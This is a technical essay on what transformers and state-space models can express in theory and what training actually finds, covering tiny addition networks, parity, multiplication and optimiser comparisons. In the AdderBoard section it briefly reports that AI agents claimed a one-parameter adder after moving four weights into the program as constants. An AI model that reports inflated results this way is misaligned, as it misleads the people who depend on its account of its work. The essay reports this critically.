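### Recurrent and linear-attention designs

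A traditional recurrent network can follow the cups with a single layer, because it updates its memory after each swap. But each update needs the result of the one before, which makes training slow. State-space models such as Mamba are designed to keep the running memory while allowing parallel training. They make the update linear, so each token multiplies the memory by a matrix and adds something. Merrill and colleagues proved, however, that the main early versions, S4 and Mamba, are also confined to TC⁰. In Mamba, the matrix only rescales each number in the memory separately. Doubling and then tripling a number gives the same result as tripling and then doubling it, so these multiplications can't record the order of the swaps.

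Newer designs use matrices that mix the numbers. In Gated DeltaNet, if we leave out its forgetting factor and the new information it adds, the update is

new memory = (I − βkkᵀ) × old memory

where I is the matrix that changes nothing, and the token determines the number β and the direction k, a list of numbers of length one. Let the memory be (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), with the 1 marking the ball's place, and choose β = 2 and k = (1, 0, −1, 0, 0)/√2. The new memory is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), so the update has swapped places 1 and 3. With β no greater than 1, the update can shrink the part of the memory that lies along k but can't reverse it, so this exact swap is impossible.

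*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts tracking problems by how a program changes its variables. In the table below, each kind of problem includes those above it, and the variables have a limited range of values.

| Kind of change | Example | Design that can follow all such changes |
|---|---|---|
| Set once | let x = 4 | Transformer with a fixed number of bits |
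| Overwritten with a stated value | x = 4, later x = 2 | Gated DeltaNet with β up to 1 |
| Changed from its own old value | x = x + 5 | Idealised transformer with about log n bits |
| Exchanged with another variable | x, y = y, x | Gated DeltaNet with β up to 2 |

If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, the third row is also the most that the idealised transformer can do in one pass. Such results depend on assumptions about arithmetic. An earlier theorem showed that linear recurrent networks whose matrices have no negative eigenvalues, including Gated DeltaNet with β up to 1, cannot solve even the light switch problem. Its proof assumed exact arithmetic, whereas *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* contains a construction that uses rounding to distinguish odd from even counts.

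Small experiments are consistent with the theory about the swaps. In *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3*, Fujii and Yamakita (2026) trained networks to track five objects through sequences of up to 64 swaps of neighbouring objects. With one block, Mamba-3 identified the final arrangement 0.78% of the time, no better than guessing among the 120 possible arrangements. Four blocks raised this to 53%, but accuracy fell to about 2% on sequences twice as long. With an update like the one above, a single block reached 100%, and 99.6% at double the length, though accuracy declined on even longer sequences.

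Merrill and Sabharwal speculated in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that any architecture as parallelisable as the transformer would have similar limits. These designs count against a strong version of that idea, because they track swaps and still train efficiently in parallel. But their memory has a fixed size, so they do worse than transformers when a task requires recalling many details from earlier text, as *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) points out. This is a reason to combine the two kinds of layer, as some large models now do.

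### Turing completeness

A system is Turing-complete if it can compute anything a Turing machine can. In 2019, Jorge Pérez and colleagues proved that transformers with chain of thought are Turing-complete. In the usual construction, the network writes one token for each step of the machine, recording the machine's state, the symbol it writes and the direction it moves along its tape. The tape itself isn't stored, so to read the current symbol, the network adds up all the past moves to get the machine's position, finds the machine's last visit to that position, and retrieves the symbol it wrote there.

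The transcript therefore serves as the Turing machine's tape, and it must be able to grow without limit. The network also needs enough precision to tell distant positions apart. Early proofs assumed numbers of unlimited precision and attention that picks out only the best match. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, extended the result to softmax attention, the kind real models use, with an encoding of relative positions. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reduces the precision needed for attention to roughly the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of steps. That grows very slowly, but a real model's precision is fixed.

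The conclusion reverses if precision can't grow. Qiao, Yu and colleagues proved in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) that one transformer with fixed weights and finite precision can't evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, even with chain of thought. On long enough inputs, its position codes begin to repeat and small attention weights round to zero. They argue that many earlier proofs avoid this problem only by building a new transformer for each maximum length. They also proved that a fixed transformer becomes Turing-complete as part of an agent, a program that runs it in a loop with outside memory and simple tools.

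Qiao and colleagues' second argument applies even with infinite precision. In a transformer with L layers, changing one earlier token in a text of length n alters the final output by at most a constant times (ln n)ᴸ⁻¹/n. This bound shrinks towards zero as the text grows, so the network can't remain confident about answers that depend on a single token. But for L = 32, the expression without its constant stays above 1 until the text is about 10⁶⁸ tokens long. The theorem is correct, but the bound places no useful limit on 32-layer models for any text that could exist.

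### What the theorems imply for general intelligence

The best-supported claim that no weights would suffice is narrow. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no weights let a fixed-depth transformer track five cups through arbitrarily many swaps in one pass. Extending this result to general intelligence would require showing that intelligence must handle inputs of unlimited length and must produce the answer in one pass, and neither is plausible.

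People can't handle problems of unlimited length either. The theorems don't give a length at which a particular model must fail, and the guarantees for 32 and 80 layers suggest that this length may be greater than many tasks require. People would also work through a written list of 1,000 swaps one by one rather than answer at a glance, and the standard of general intelligence used here allows a model to do the same. When the model can write out its steps, the TC⁰ limit no longer applies, including to the step-by-step search behind the foresight objection.

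The remaining limit is on how many steps a model can perform in sequence. A model with 100 layers that may write a million tokens can run about 100 million layers in sequence. If a task needs a trillion dependent operations, no weights will let the model perform them all itself, so it would have to write a program and run it, as a person would. No theorem shows that skilled intellectual work in general needs more steps than a model can take, and it is hard to see how one could, since nobody has defined such work as a formal problem.

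The theorems also don't cover learning, so they can't explain every failure on the tasks they describe. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* tested four recent commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, by asking them for the final values of variables after long lists of changes. They did well when each change stated the new value. When changes depended on old values or swapped variables, accuracy fell to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens of input. With suitable weights, a transformer can solve all of these problems using a chain of thought proportional in length to the input. If the models were free to write that much, they failed because of how they had learned to use the chain of thought.

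## Weights built by hand and weights found by training

A theorem can show that good weights exist without giving their values. For some small tasks, though, people have written such weights by hand and checked that they work. If training then fails to find good weights for the same network, the cause can't be a limit on what the architecture can express.

### Adding ten-digit numbers

AdderBoard is a contest to make the smallest transformer that can add two whole numbers of up to ten digits. An entry must get at least 99% of 10,000 random sums right. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a machine-learning researcher, started the contest in early 2026 after giving two AI coding agents the same prompt, to train the smallest adder they could. Anthropic's Claude Code produced a network with 6,080 parameters, and OpenAI's Codex produced one with 1,644. Other people soon made far smaller ones.

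The rules are meant to stop the surrounding program from doing the arithmetic. The network must contain attention, write its answer one digit at a time and read each digit back before writing the next. The code that runs it must be general enough to run any other transformer. Entrants may lay out the numbers however they choose, including backwards. One list ranks networks whose weights came from a general-purpose training method, and another ranks networks with weights set by hand.

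Papailiopoulos breaks addition into pairing the digits in each column, adding each pair, and carrying. Attention can do the pairing. If each number has ten digits followed by a separator, the two digits in a column are always 11 places apart, so a position code that repeats every 11 places is the same for both. The attention weights then only need to pick out the positions with the right code. The feed-forward part can add the two digits and the carry.

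To find the carry, the network can use what it has already written, provided that it writes the units first. Let a and b be the digits of the previous column, and z the digit that the network wrote for that column. Then

a + b − z = 10 or 9 if the column produced a carry, and 0 or −1 if it did not

where the lower value in each case applies if the column had itself received a carry. A single unit that tests whether a + b − z is above 5 therefore recovers the carry. In 57 + 68, the network writes 5 for the units, and 7 + 8 − 5 = 10, so it carries. It writes 2 for the tens, and 5 + 6 − 2 = 9, so it carries again and finishes with 1. Read backwards, 5, 2, 1 is 125.

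*Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* takes another approach that works. In its 36-parameter network, attention weights each digit by the appropriate power of ten. This puts the whole sum in one number, from which the network works out the answer's digits one by one. The method needs at least 11 digits of precision, but ordinary 32-bit numbers hold only about seven. The builder doubts that a transformer could feasibly learn this solution, because its very large output scores would almost certainly make training unstable and hardly anyone trains with 64-bit numbers.

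In April 2026 the smallest hand-coded entry on the leaderboard had 10 parameters and the smallest trained entry had 62. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev and Claude, 2026) describes a trained network with 57 parameters that gets all 10,010 test sums right, including ten chosen for their difficulty. (Claude, Anthropic's language model, is listed as a co-author.) No smaller trained network seems to have appeared since. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) reports a hand-coded network with five parameters that also passes every test. This network, which an AI agent designed in eight minutes, also gets its carries by reading back the digits it has written.

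### Why the parameter counts are hard to compare

Zarechnev and Claude put the hand-coded minimum at 36 to 40 parameters. They attributed the ratio of 57 to 40, about 1.43, to gradient descent having to find the solution rather than starting with it. With the ten-parameter network as the minimum, the ratio is 5.7, and with Ganesan's network it is 11.4. Since the ratio rises whenever someone designs a smaller network by hand, it is a poor measure of the limits of gradient descent.

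The networks also have different architectures. The hand-coded ten-parameter entry represents each token with two numbers, whereas the 57-parameter network uses five and a different position code. The hand-coded entry therefore proves that ten weights are enough in its own architecture, but not that the 57-parameter network could do without most of its weights. A cleaner test would train the ten-parameter network from many random starts.

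At this size, the parameter count depends heavily on the counting convention. Under AdderBoard's rules, a value counts once even if the network uses it in several places, and fixed position codes don't count. The 57-parameter network uses one table of ten weights for three jobs, and it would have 67 parameters if the ten numbers that training never changes were counted. Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* sets out the rules of the investment firm's separate contest, which does count frozen parameters. The 36-parameter adder has 95 non-zero weights if every copy counts, and its builder lists conventions that would reduce the count to about 12. *TinyAdder*, a set of hand-made versions, includes a nine-parameter network described there as pushing the rules. In a later session of Ganesan's experiment, agents claimed to have reached a single parameter, but they had moved four weights into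 the program as constants.

These totals don't count much of the knowledge needed for addition, because it is built into the design. A position code that repeats every 11 places already encodes which digits belong together. The architecture can save weights in the same way. Liu guesses in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition* that a recurrent network would need fewer than ten parameters, because it could keep the current digit in one unit and the carry in another.

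### How the training data changed the result

Long carries are very rare in random sums. A column starts a carry when its digits add up to 10 or more, as 45 of the 100 possible pairs do. It passes on a carry from the previous column, without starting one itself, only when its digits add up to exactly 9, as 10 pairs do. A carry that starts in the units and runs through all nine remaining columns, as in 9,999,999,999 + 1, therefore occurs in about one random sum in 2.2 billion. A network that failed whenever a carry ran through three or more further columns would still get about 99.7% of random sums right.

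Zarechnev and Claude at first made 30% of the training examples carry-heavy and removed them once the network got more than 90% of tokens right. With a 75-parameter network, about one random start in ten succeeded. They then raised the share to 80% and reduced it on a fixed schedule, and all three random starts that they report for a 74-parameter network succeeded. The schedule mattered because, at the higher share, the old rule produced a cycle in which accuracy rose, the carry-heavy examples were removed, accuracy fell, and the examples were added back.

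At the earlier success rate of one in ten, three successes out of three would have had a probability of one in a thousand, so the improvement is probably real. But the experiment changed the share of hard examples, the schedule and a detail of the network at once, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed. Zarechnev, who publishes the code as evindor, calls the write-up a weekend project and not a real scientific paper.

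Nine in ten random starts failed, even though the successful starts showed that the architecture could express addition. The failures look like an optimisation problem, since changing only the random start was enough to fix them. But the later runs suggest that better examples would also have fixed most of them, which makes them look like a data problem.

The architecture also affects which weights training can find. In a network that represented each token with six numbers, accuracy did not rise above 61.5% when three normalisation steps had to share their weights. The same restriction caused no trouble in a network with five numbers per token. Someone who had tried only the six-number network would have concluded that the steps need separate weights.

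A network can also fail simply because training stopped too early. For roughly the first 20,000 steps, these networks get 50% to 70% of individual tokens right but almost no complete sums. Then, within a few thousand steps, the share of correct sums jumps from near zero to over 90%, a pattern that researchers call grokking. Anyone who stopped before the jump could have wrongly blamed the optimiser, the data or the architecture. A single failed run therefore can't show which factor limits the model. Finding out takes separate experiments that change one factor at a time, and even then more than one change may fix the failure.

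### Compiling programs into weights

Setting weights by hand is slow, so researchers have written compilers that do it automatically. RASP, which Gail Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Tracr, from DeepMind, turns programs in a version of RASP into transformer weights. ALTA, a later language and compiler from Peter Shaw and colleagues (2024), also allows loops.

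Tracr compiles a program into the weights of a working transformer, without training. Suppose the program must report what share of the tokens so far are exclamation marks. Its first instruction writes 1 for an exclamation mark and 0 for anything else. This works on each position separately, so Tracr puts it in the feed-forward part. The second instruction averages those values over all positions so far, so Tracr produces an attention head that gives those positions equal weight. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the list of numbers that represents a token, so the variables don't interfere with each other.

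A compiled network can also be compared with a trained one. According to Saldyt and Kambhampati, the ALTA researchers did this for parity, the problem of deciding whether a list of bits contains an odd number of ones. One program goes through the list and flips its answer at every 1. Another adds up the ones and then checks whether the total is odd. Trained transformers behaved like the second program, although only the first is correct for lists of any length.

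Saldyt and Kambhampati studied graph attention networks, which are related to the transformer but let each point of a graph attend only to its neighbours. They trained these networks to imitate three standard algorithms. Breadth-first search explores all the neighbours of a point before going further, depth-first search follows one path to its end before turning back, and Bellman–Ford finds shortest routes. The networks were about 99% accurate at all three on graphs of sizes seen in training. The first column of the table gives their average accuracy, over at least 128 runs for each algorithm, when the test included longer problems.

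| Algorithm | With intermediate steps in the training data | Without intermediate steps |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Bellman–Ford | 86.6% | 90.1% |
| Depth-first search | 11.8% | 16.5% |

Breadth-first search can explore many points at once, but depth-first search seems to require one step after another. Saldyt and Kambhampati tested two other explanations for the gap in accuracy between them. When they made the training examples for breadth-first search as drawn-out as those for depth-first search, breadth-first accuracy was still 92.9%. When they simplified the depth-first examples, depth-first accuracy was still 11.7%. Their preliminary hypothesis is that gradient descent is best at learning algorithms that many processors could carry out together in a few steps.

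The evidence that good weights existed is weaker for depth-first search, because Saldyt and Kambhampati describe compiled weights only for breadth-first search and Bellman–Ford. The largest gap in the table might therefore partly reflect the architecture. For Bellman–Ford, they added a route for the lengths of connections, because the standard network had no natural place to keep a running distance. The trained networks had about five million parameters, which was more than enough, since the compiled algorithm fits in a network of about 500.

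Even when the trained networks performed well, they did not learn the textbook algorithm. In the networks trained on breadth-first search and Bellman–Ford, attention slightly resembled the compiled version for the first few steps, then diverged. Saldyt and Kambhampati also started training from compiled weights and found that, depending on the order of the data, training could move the network away from the correct solution. They had expected this instability because compiled weights are mostly zeros and look nothing like learned ones. Gradient descent may therefore fail to find the solution an engineer would write, and may lose it even when training starts there.

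### Why parity is hard to learn

Parity is a good test because people have built transformers for it by hand. In 2022, David Chiang and Peter Cholak published a construction that works for lists of any length. Yet ordinary training usually fails on long lists, or finds weights that fail on lists longer than those in training.

Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin offered an explanation in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024). A function is sensitive if changing a single input often changes its output. Changing any one of 101 bits changes their parity. A majority vote among the same bits is much less sensitive, because a single bit can change the result only when the vote is almost tied. On average, only about eight of the 101 bits could each change the result on its own.

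Suppose the network computes parity by averaging all the bits. Changing one bit moves the average by only 1/101, but the answer has to switch between odd and even each time. The network must therefore greatly amplify small differences, which also amplifies small errors in its weights. Hahn and Rofin proved that a similar difficulty applies to transformers generally. Weights that compute a highly sensitive function of a long input lie in a very narrow region, where a slight change ruins the result. Gradient descent from a random start is unlikely to find such a region, and the difficulty grows with the length of the input.

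Their account also explains why writing out intermediate steps helps. If the network writes the running parity after every bit, or the ball's place after every swap, each new token depends on only two inputs. The architecture and optimiser can stay the same, but the training data must include the running answers, or training must reward the network for producing them.

### Multiplication and the missing middle digits

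In multiplication, some digits of the answer are much harder to get than others. Let a₀ to a₃ be the digits of one four-digit number, starting with the units, and b₀ to b₃ those of the other. The units digit of the product depends only on a₀b₀. The fourth digit depends on

a₀b₃ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ + a₃b₀ + the carry from the first three columns

and that carry depends on six other products. The network therefore needs ten products to write one digit.

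*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai et al., 2025) found that standard training gave less than 1% accuracy on the multiplication problems tested. The networks learned some of the outer digits but not the middle ones. Another method reached 100% with a network of the same size. It starts with training examples that include all the working, then removes it a little at a time until the network goes straight from the question to the answer.

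The final network receives no intermediate steps when it is tested, so its weights would also have worked in the standard network, but standard training failed to find them. Bai and colleagues found that the successful network had learned to store products of pairs of digits at earlier positions and retrieve them later. The standard network had settled into a solution without these long-range connections, and small changes to its weights apparently did not move it away from that solution.

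The University of Chicago, where some of the researchers work, describes a repair that uses no written working. The researchers added a second training objective that made the network's internal activity predict the running sum at each step. With it, a two-layer network that had completely failed reached 99% accuracy. In both repairs, someone who already knew how to multiply had to specify the useful intermediate results, which the questions and answers alone do not supply. The repairs therefore show that better weights existed and that gradient descent could reach them with guidance, but not that a better optimiser would find them without that guidance.

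### When the output layer weakens the training signal

Training can also fail on a task much simpler than arithmetic. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) trained transformers on SpamLang, an artificial language in which every text repeats a single symbol. The network only needs to copy the first symbol. They proved that suitable weights exist for any number of different symbols, even if the network represents each symbol with only two numbers before the output layer.

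Their network had 576 such numbers and 106 million weights, not counting the tables that translate to and from tokens. It learned the language with a vocabulary of 1,024 symbols. Learning became harder as they enlarged the vocabulary, and at 131,072 symbols none of the step sizes they tried worked properly. Some networks repeated a symbol for a few tokens and then drifted to others.

Godey and Artzi attribute this to the output layer, which turns the network's last D numbers into a score for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary. The loss gives a gradient with V components, one per score, but only D numbers pass back to the earlier layers. The part of the gradient that is lost describes changes to the scores that no change in the D numbers could produce. In several families of trained models, including GPT-2, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, this part made up 95% to 99% of the gradient's length.

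The percentage makes the loss of gradient sound slightly worse than it is. The lost and surviving parts are at right angles, so by Pythagoras's theorem, if the lost part has 98% of the original length, the surviving part has √(1 − 0.98²), or about 20%. The surviving part is also still the correct gradient for the earlier layers, but it gives them an inefficient direction. Godey and Artzi found that moving the scores in that direction reduced the loss far less than an equally large move along the full gradient.

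SpamLang doesn't completely rule out a shortage of data. With the largest vocabulary, each symbol appeared about 300 times on average, but since each text repeats just one symbol, those appearances came from far fewer texts.

Godey and Artzi also tested the effect on ordinary language. They trained eight models with about two billion weights each on 11 billion tokens of web text. The models had the same layers, but the channel into the output layer ranged in width from 32 to 4,096 numbers. The widest model reached the narrowest one's final loss after 700 million tokens, about a sixteenth as many. Even widening the channel from 2,048 to 4,096 raised the average score on standard tests by 0.55.

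These runs don't separate optimisation from expressibility as well as SpamLang does. A channel of 32 numbers is enough to give the most likely next token the right probability, but not to give every token the right probability at once. The loss depends on all of them, so even a perfect optimiser would probably leave part of the gap. The narrowest models also had up to 10% fewer weights, though Godey and Artzi think this difference is too small to explain the results.

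They tried several fixes that kept the standard output layer, including a penalty for updates that pointed away from the full gradient, but all of them slowed training. They therefore call for new output layer designs, which would change the architecture to help optimisation.

### Learning from another network's outputs

Distillation can show that better weights exist even when nobody knows how to build them by hand. Researchers train a student network on a teacher network's outputs and compare it with a network of the same architecture trained on the original labels. If the student does better on new examples, the architecture can hold better weights than training on the labels found.

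In *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (2014), Jimmy Ba and Rich Caruana trained a shallow network to imitate a group of deeper networks. On a speech-recognition test, a shallow network with about 180 million weights had an error rate of 20.0% when trained this way, compared with 23.6% when the same design learned from labels. Much of the failure of shallow networks to match deep ones therefore came from how people trained them, although it had looked like a limit of their architecture.

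Distillation may reduce estimation error, in the terms of the standard split, without any improvement in the optimiser, so its success doesn't mean that the optimiser was at fault. A label may give only the word "truck", whereas a teacher may put the probability of a truck at 80% and a car at 19%, which gives the student more information about the picture. The teacher can also reduce the effect of mistakes in the labels and supply answers for unlabelled examples. Ba and Caruana used many extra unlabelled pictures in this way in their image experiments.

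A stricter test gives the teacher and the student the same architecture, so the teacher's own weights would solve the student's task perfectly. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton et al., 2021) found that students often still disagreed with their teachers, even on inputs used for the distillation. Students that started close enough to the teacher's weights did learn to match it, but those that started further away settled on worse solutions. This is strong evidence of an optimisation failure, since the architecture could copy the teacher exactly and the training examples contained the teacher's answers.

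The failure may not have done any harm. Stanton and colleagues also found that a student that matched its teacher more closely was not always more accurate on new examples, so a student can miss the best solution to the imitation task and still be as good at the task people care about.

### Limits of the comparison with large models

People can build an adder because they know a method for addition. The builder of the 36-parameter network remarks that nobody, or at least not the builder, could build a network by hand to write poetry. For most of what people want from a language model, there are no known good weights to compare with the trained ones. The small experiments show that training can miss good weights, but not how often this happens in a particular large model or how much better the missed weights would be.

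AdderBoard also pushes entrants towards the network sizes that are hardest to train. Claude Code's 6,080-parameter network got every test sum right, but Papailiopoulos reports that early entrants' accuracy collapsed below about 800 parameters. A large language model has far more weights available for addition, though it also has to use them for many other skills. But more layers don't always help. The University of Chicago reports that standard training on multiplication failed for networks with two to 12 layers.

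Most of these networks also had to answer without writing out intermediate steps, whereas a language model can use a chain of thought. If training teaches language models when and how to do so, the experiments on parity and multiplication are weaker evidence of a limit on language models than they seem.

Training on many subjects at once could make good solutions either easier or harder to find. A language model may learn part of an algorithm from one kind of text and use it in another, whereas a network trained only on sums has to learn the whole algorithm from sums. But the small adder failed from nine in ten starting points even when 30% of its examples were rich in carries, and the proportion in ordinary text is far smaller.

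## Searching for better weights in language models

Nobody knows the ideal weights for a language model, so researchers can only search in different ways and see whether the same architecture performs better. They have tried new optimisers, random changes to trained weights, and rewards for correct answers.

### Reaching good weights sooner, or reaching better ones

People often confuse the claim that a new optimiser trains models faster with the claim that it finds solutions an older one would miss. Suppose AdamW brings a model's loss down to 3.0 after 10 billion tokens and Muon does so after 7 billion. Muon has saved data and computation, but AdamW reaches equally good weights by this measure after 3 billion more tokens. For Muon to have found a solution that AdamW would miss, either AdamW must level off at a higher loss however long it runs, or the two models must behave differently at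 the same loss.

With a fixed training budget, the two claims partly overlap, because a developer who can train on only 7 billion tokens gets better weights from the faster optimiser. But a 30% saving can't explain a large gap between today's models and general intelligence, since developers with the slower optimiser can make up the difference by training longer.

### How much faster the new optimisers are

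Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten other optimisers, several of which were reputed to be about twice as fast. They trace much of that reputation to badly tuned baselines. Changing only AdamW's step size in a recipe that many earlier comparisons had copied made it up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million weights.

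Wen and colleagues therefore tuned each optimiser separately, changing one setting at a time until no change lowered the loss by much. They then fitted a curve of AdamW's loss against the amount of training data, and used it to estimate how much data AdamW would need to match each of the other optimisers. If an optimiser reaches a loss with 10 billion tokens that AdamW would need 13 billion to reach, its speedup is 1.3.

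No optimiser had a speedup above about 1.4. The fastest, including Muon and SOAP, work on a whole table of weights together. SOAP runs AdamW along axes that it computes for each table. Their speedup shrank from up to 1.4 in models with 130 million weights to about 1.1 in models with 1.2 billion. At the larger size, the lower loss did not produce better test results. After training on 193 billion tokens, the AdamW model averaged 67.15% on ten tests of language and common sense, and the Muon model averaged 66.98%.

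Wen and colleagues fitted a curve to 16 runs, and it predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at seven billion weights and about 20 tokens per weight. This prediction is shaky because a model that size is almost six times the size of any they trained. DeepSeek also chose Muon for a model with 1.6 trillion weights, which suggests that Muon isn't worse at that scale. The ranking depends on the amount of data too, and SOAP overtook Muon when there was much more data per weight. Semenov and colleagues, who used smaller batches, found that Muon did worse than two refinements of AdamW. Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement largely to the batch size.

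These comparisons also leave some possible improvements untested. All the optimisers use gradients that pass back through the same output layer, so none of them can recover what Godey and Artzi believe is lost there.

### Gauss–Newton training as an estimate of the remaining room

The gradient gives the slope of the loss but not the curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes. Newton's method uses both. For a single weight w with loss 2w², the slope at w = 3 is 12 and the curvature is 4. Newton's method divides the slope by the curvature and subtracts the result, 3, from the weight, which reaches the minimum at zero in one step. Gradient descent would do the same only if its step size happened to be 1/4.

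In a network, the curvature is a table with an entry for every pair of weights. A model with 150 million weights would need about 2 × 10¹⁶ entries, far too many to store. Practical optimisers such as SOAP use cheap approximations that treat each layer separately. Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, asked how much speed these approximations lose. They used the Gauss–Newton version of the method, which keeps the curvature of the loss but ignores the curvature of the network itself. This prevents negative curvature, which would wrongly suggest that the loss could fall without limit. Each step has four parts:

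1. Replace the network with a linear approximation around its present weights.
2. Replace the loss of that approximation with a quadratic, which is shaped like a bowl.
3. Search for the bottom of the bowl by taking many small steps with Muon.
4. Move the real weights along the line towards that point, stopping where the real loss is lowest.

The method never writes out the table of curvatures, because it needs only the effect of the table on particular directions.

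On a model with 150 million weights, Gauss–Newton reached a loss of 3.25 in 54 steps. SOAP took 292 steps, and Muon took about 16 times as many as Gauss–Newton. A version of Gauss–Newton that treated each layer separately took 78 steps, so most of the gain doesn't depend on information about how the layers interact. In principle, layer-by-layer optimisers like those in use today could need far fewer steps.

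Gauss–Newton saved steps, but each of its 54 steps used 240 million tokens. The total was about 13 billion, over four times the usual 20 tokens per weight. When Abreu and colleagues limited every method to about three billion tokens, its advantage depended on batch size. With batches of 120 million tokens, Gauss–Newton ended at a loss of 3.45 and AdamW above 4.4. But batches of 1.2 million let AdamW take many more steps in sequence and reach 3.4, slightly better than Gauss–Newton's result from the same amount of data.

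A company with enough processors could finish training sooner by using very large batches, and the time saved may be large. The experiment provides no evidence that training could find much better weights. Abreu and colleagues treat Muon with small batches as the upper limit on their method's performance, because their method applies the same Muon steps to an approximation of the network instead of the network itself. They also doubt that they found the exact bottom of each bowl, so a more precise version might do better at large batch sizes.

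### Whether different optimisers find different solutions

A neural network's loss surface has many low points, and the path an optimiser takes can determine which one it reaches. If the surface were a single bowl, every sound optimiser would eventually reach the same bottom, and they would differ only in speed. Pascanu and colleagues argue that researchers should choose optimisers partly for the kind of solution they find.

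Pascanu and colleagues' clearest example is Power-propagation, which favours solutions in which most weights are close to zero. It replaces each weight w with a power of another number, such as φ³, and trains φ. By the chain rule, the gradient for φ is then 3φ² times the gradient for w. This factor is 3 when φ = 1 but only 0.03 when φ = 0.1, so small weights hardly move and training relies on the ones that are already large. Engineers can then delete most of the small weights with little harm. Pascanu and colleagues show that an optimiser could produce the same effect without replacing the weights, by scaling each step according to the size of the weight. Such an optimiser may be slower, so it could lose a contest based on speed even if people wanted the solutions it finds.

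It is much less certain whether optimisers make a comparable difference to what language models can do. Pascanu and colleagues' experiments used small networks and handwritten digits. Wen and colleagues found that training loss and loss on new text followed roughly the same trend for all their optimisers, so none led to much better generalisation than the others. But average loss can hide a difference in one skill, as it does with long addition. Neither their comparison nor the Gauss–Newton experiment tested whether one optimiser can produce an ability that another never does.

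### Random changes to trained weights

Another kind of search looks for better weights near those of a trained model. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made 5,000 copies of a model and added a small random number to every weight in each copy. They scored each copy on 200 training questions, kept the best 50, and combined their answers to new questions by vote.

For comparison, they took a majority vote among repeated answers from the unchanged model. They also trained the model with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. GRPO generates several answers to each question, scores them, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for models from the Qwen and Olmo families. GSM8K consists of school-level word problems, and MATH-500 consists of competition problems. Countdown problems require combining given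 numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target.

| Model and test | Unchanged model | Unchanged model, voting | GRPO, one answer | Best 50 random copies, voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights, GSM8K | 58.8 | 69.1 | 72.1 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion, GSM8K | 79.8 | 82.5 | 83.2 | 87.1 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, 7 billion, Countdown | 64.8 | 66.8 | 68.5 | 85.0 |
| Olmo 3 base, 7 billion, MATH-500 | 31.3 | 36.2 | 52.0 | 59.3 |

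The scores in the last column benefit from a vote among 50 models, whereas the GRPO model answers once. With voting, the GRPO-trained Olmo 3 Instruct model reached about 79% on Countdown. Gan and Isola think the success of guessing shows that good weights for a particular task are common around a well-trained model, but they don't claim that guessing is a better method.

Gan and Isola also distilled the 50 models into a single model with the original architecture. The distilled model with 1.5 billion weights scored 74.9% on GSM8K, and the one with three billion scored 84.3%. So a single set of weights in the same architecture can do better on this test than the original weights.

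Such weights were common only around larger models. On GSM8K, 64% of random changes to a model with 32 billion weights left it at least as good as before, while every random change to a model with 0.5 billion weights made it worse. Guessing from untrained weights achieved almost nothing at any size. An experiment with simple curves suggests why training matters. A small network learned to continue several kinds of curve, including waves, straight lines and sawtooths, and slight changes to its weights could make it better at each kind. Another network, trained only on straight lines, was already nearly perfect at them, and slight changes to its weights did not improve it.

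These scores are weaker evidence for generally better weights than they appear, because the copies that improved most at one task usually got worse at others. Gan and Isola conclude that the trained weights are a compromise among many tasks, while nearby weights are specialised for particular ones. Improving a model on one test while making it worse at chemistry or story-writing does not bring it closer to general intelligence.

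Some of the improvement was also superficial. Gan and Isola found that, for the three-billion-weight model on GSM8K, 19.0 percentage points of the gain came from fixing answers that had been wrong only in format, such as a correct number without the required marker in front. Another 12.3 points came from problems the original model had solved incorrectly, though some of these points may come from voting rather than better weights. The gains also levelled off as Gan and Isola tried more copies and larger models. They suggest that further progress may require searching further from the trained weights, where good settings may again be too rare to find by guessing.

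### Training 13 numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, restricted the search much more severely. Their method, TinyLoRA, is an extreme form of LoRA, a common way to adapt a model cheaply. LoRA leaves a table of weights W fixed and adds the product of two thin tables, so training adjusts millions of numbers instead of billions. TinyLoRA instead uses

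new W = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

where U, Σ and V describe the strongest patterns already present in W, and the P's are small tables of random numbers. None of these changes during training. Training adjusts only the v's, and different layers can share them. It is as if someone had attached 13 dials to the model, each of which changes a great many weights in a fixed pattern.

Morris and colleagues used GRPO to train a small number of parameters, rewarding the model when its final answer was exactly right. With 13 trainable parameters, a Qwen2.5 model with 7.6 billion weights improved from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, and with 120 it reached 95%. When they trained the model to imitate written solutions instead, 13 parameters raised its score only to 83%.

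They explain the difference by how much information a model has to absorb. A reward that marks an answer right or wrong carries at most one bit. A written solution contains far more, including incidental choices of wording, which training by imitation can't separate from the parts that matter.

Training on harder problems gave similar results. The table gives the model's average score on six mathematics tests.

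| Numbers that training could change | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 40.3 |
| 13 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 53.2 |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2 |

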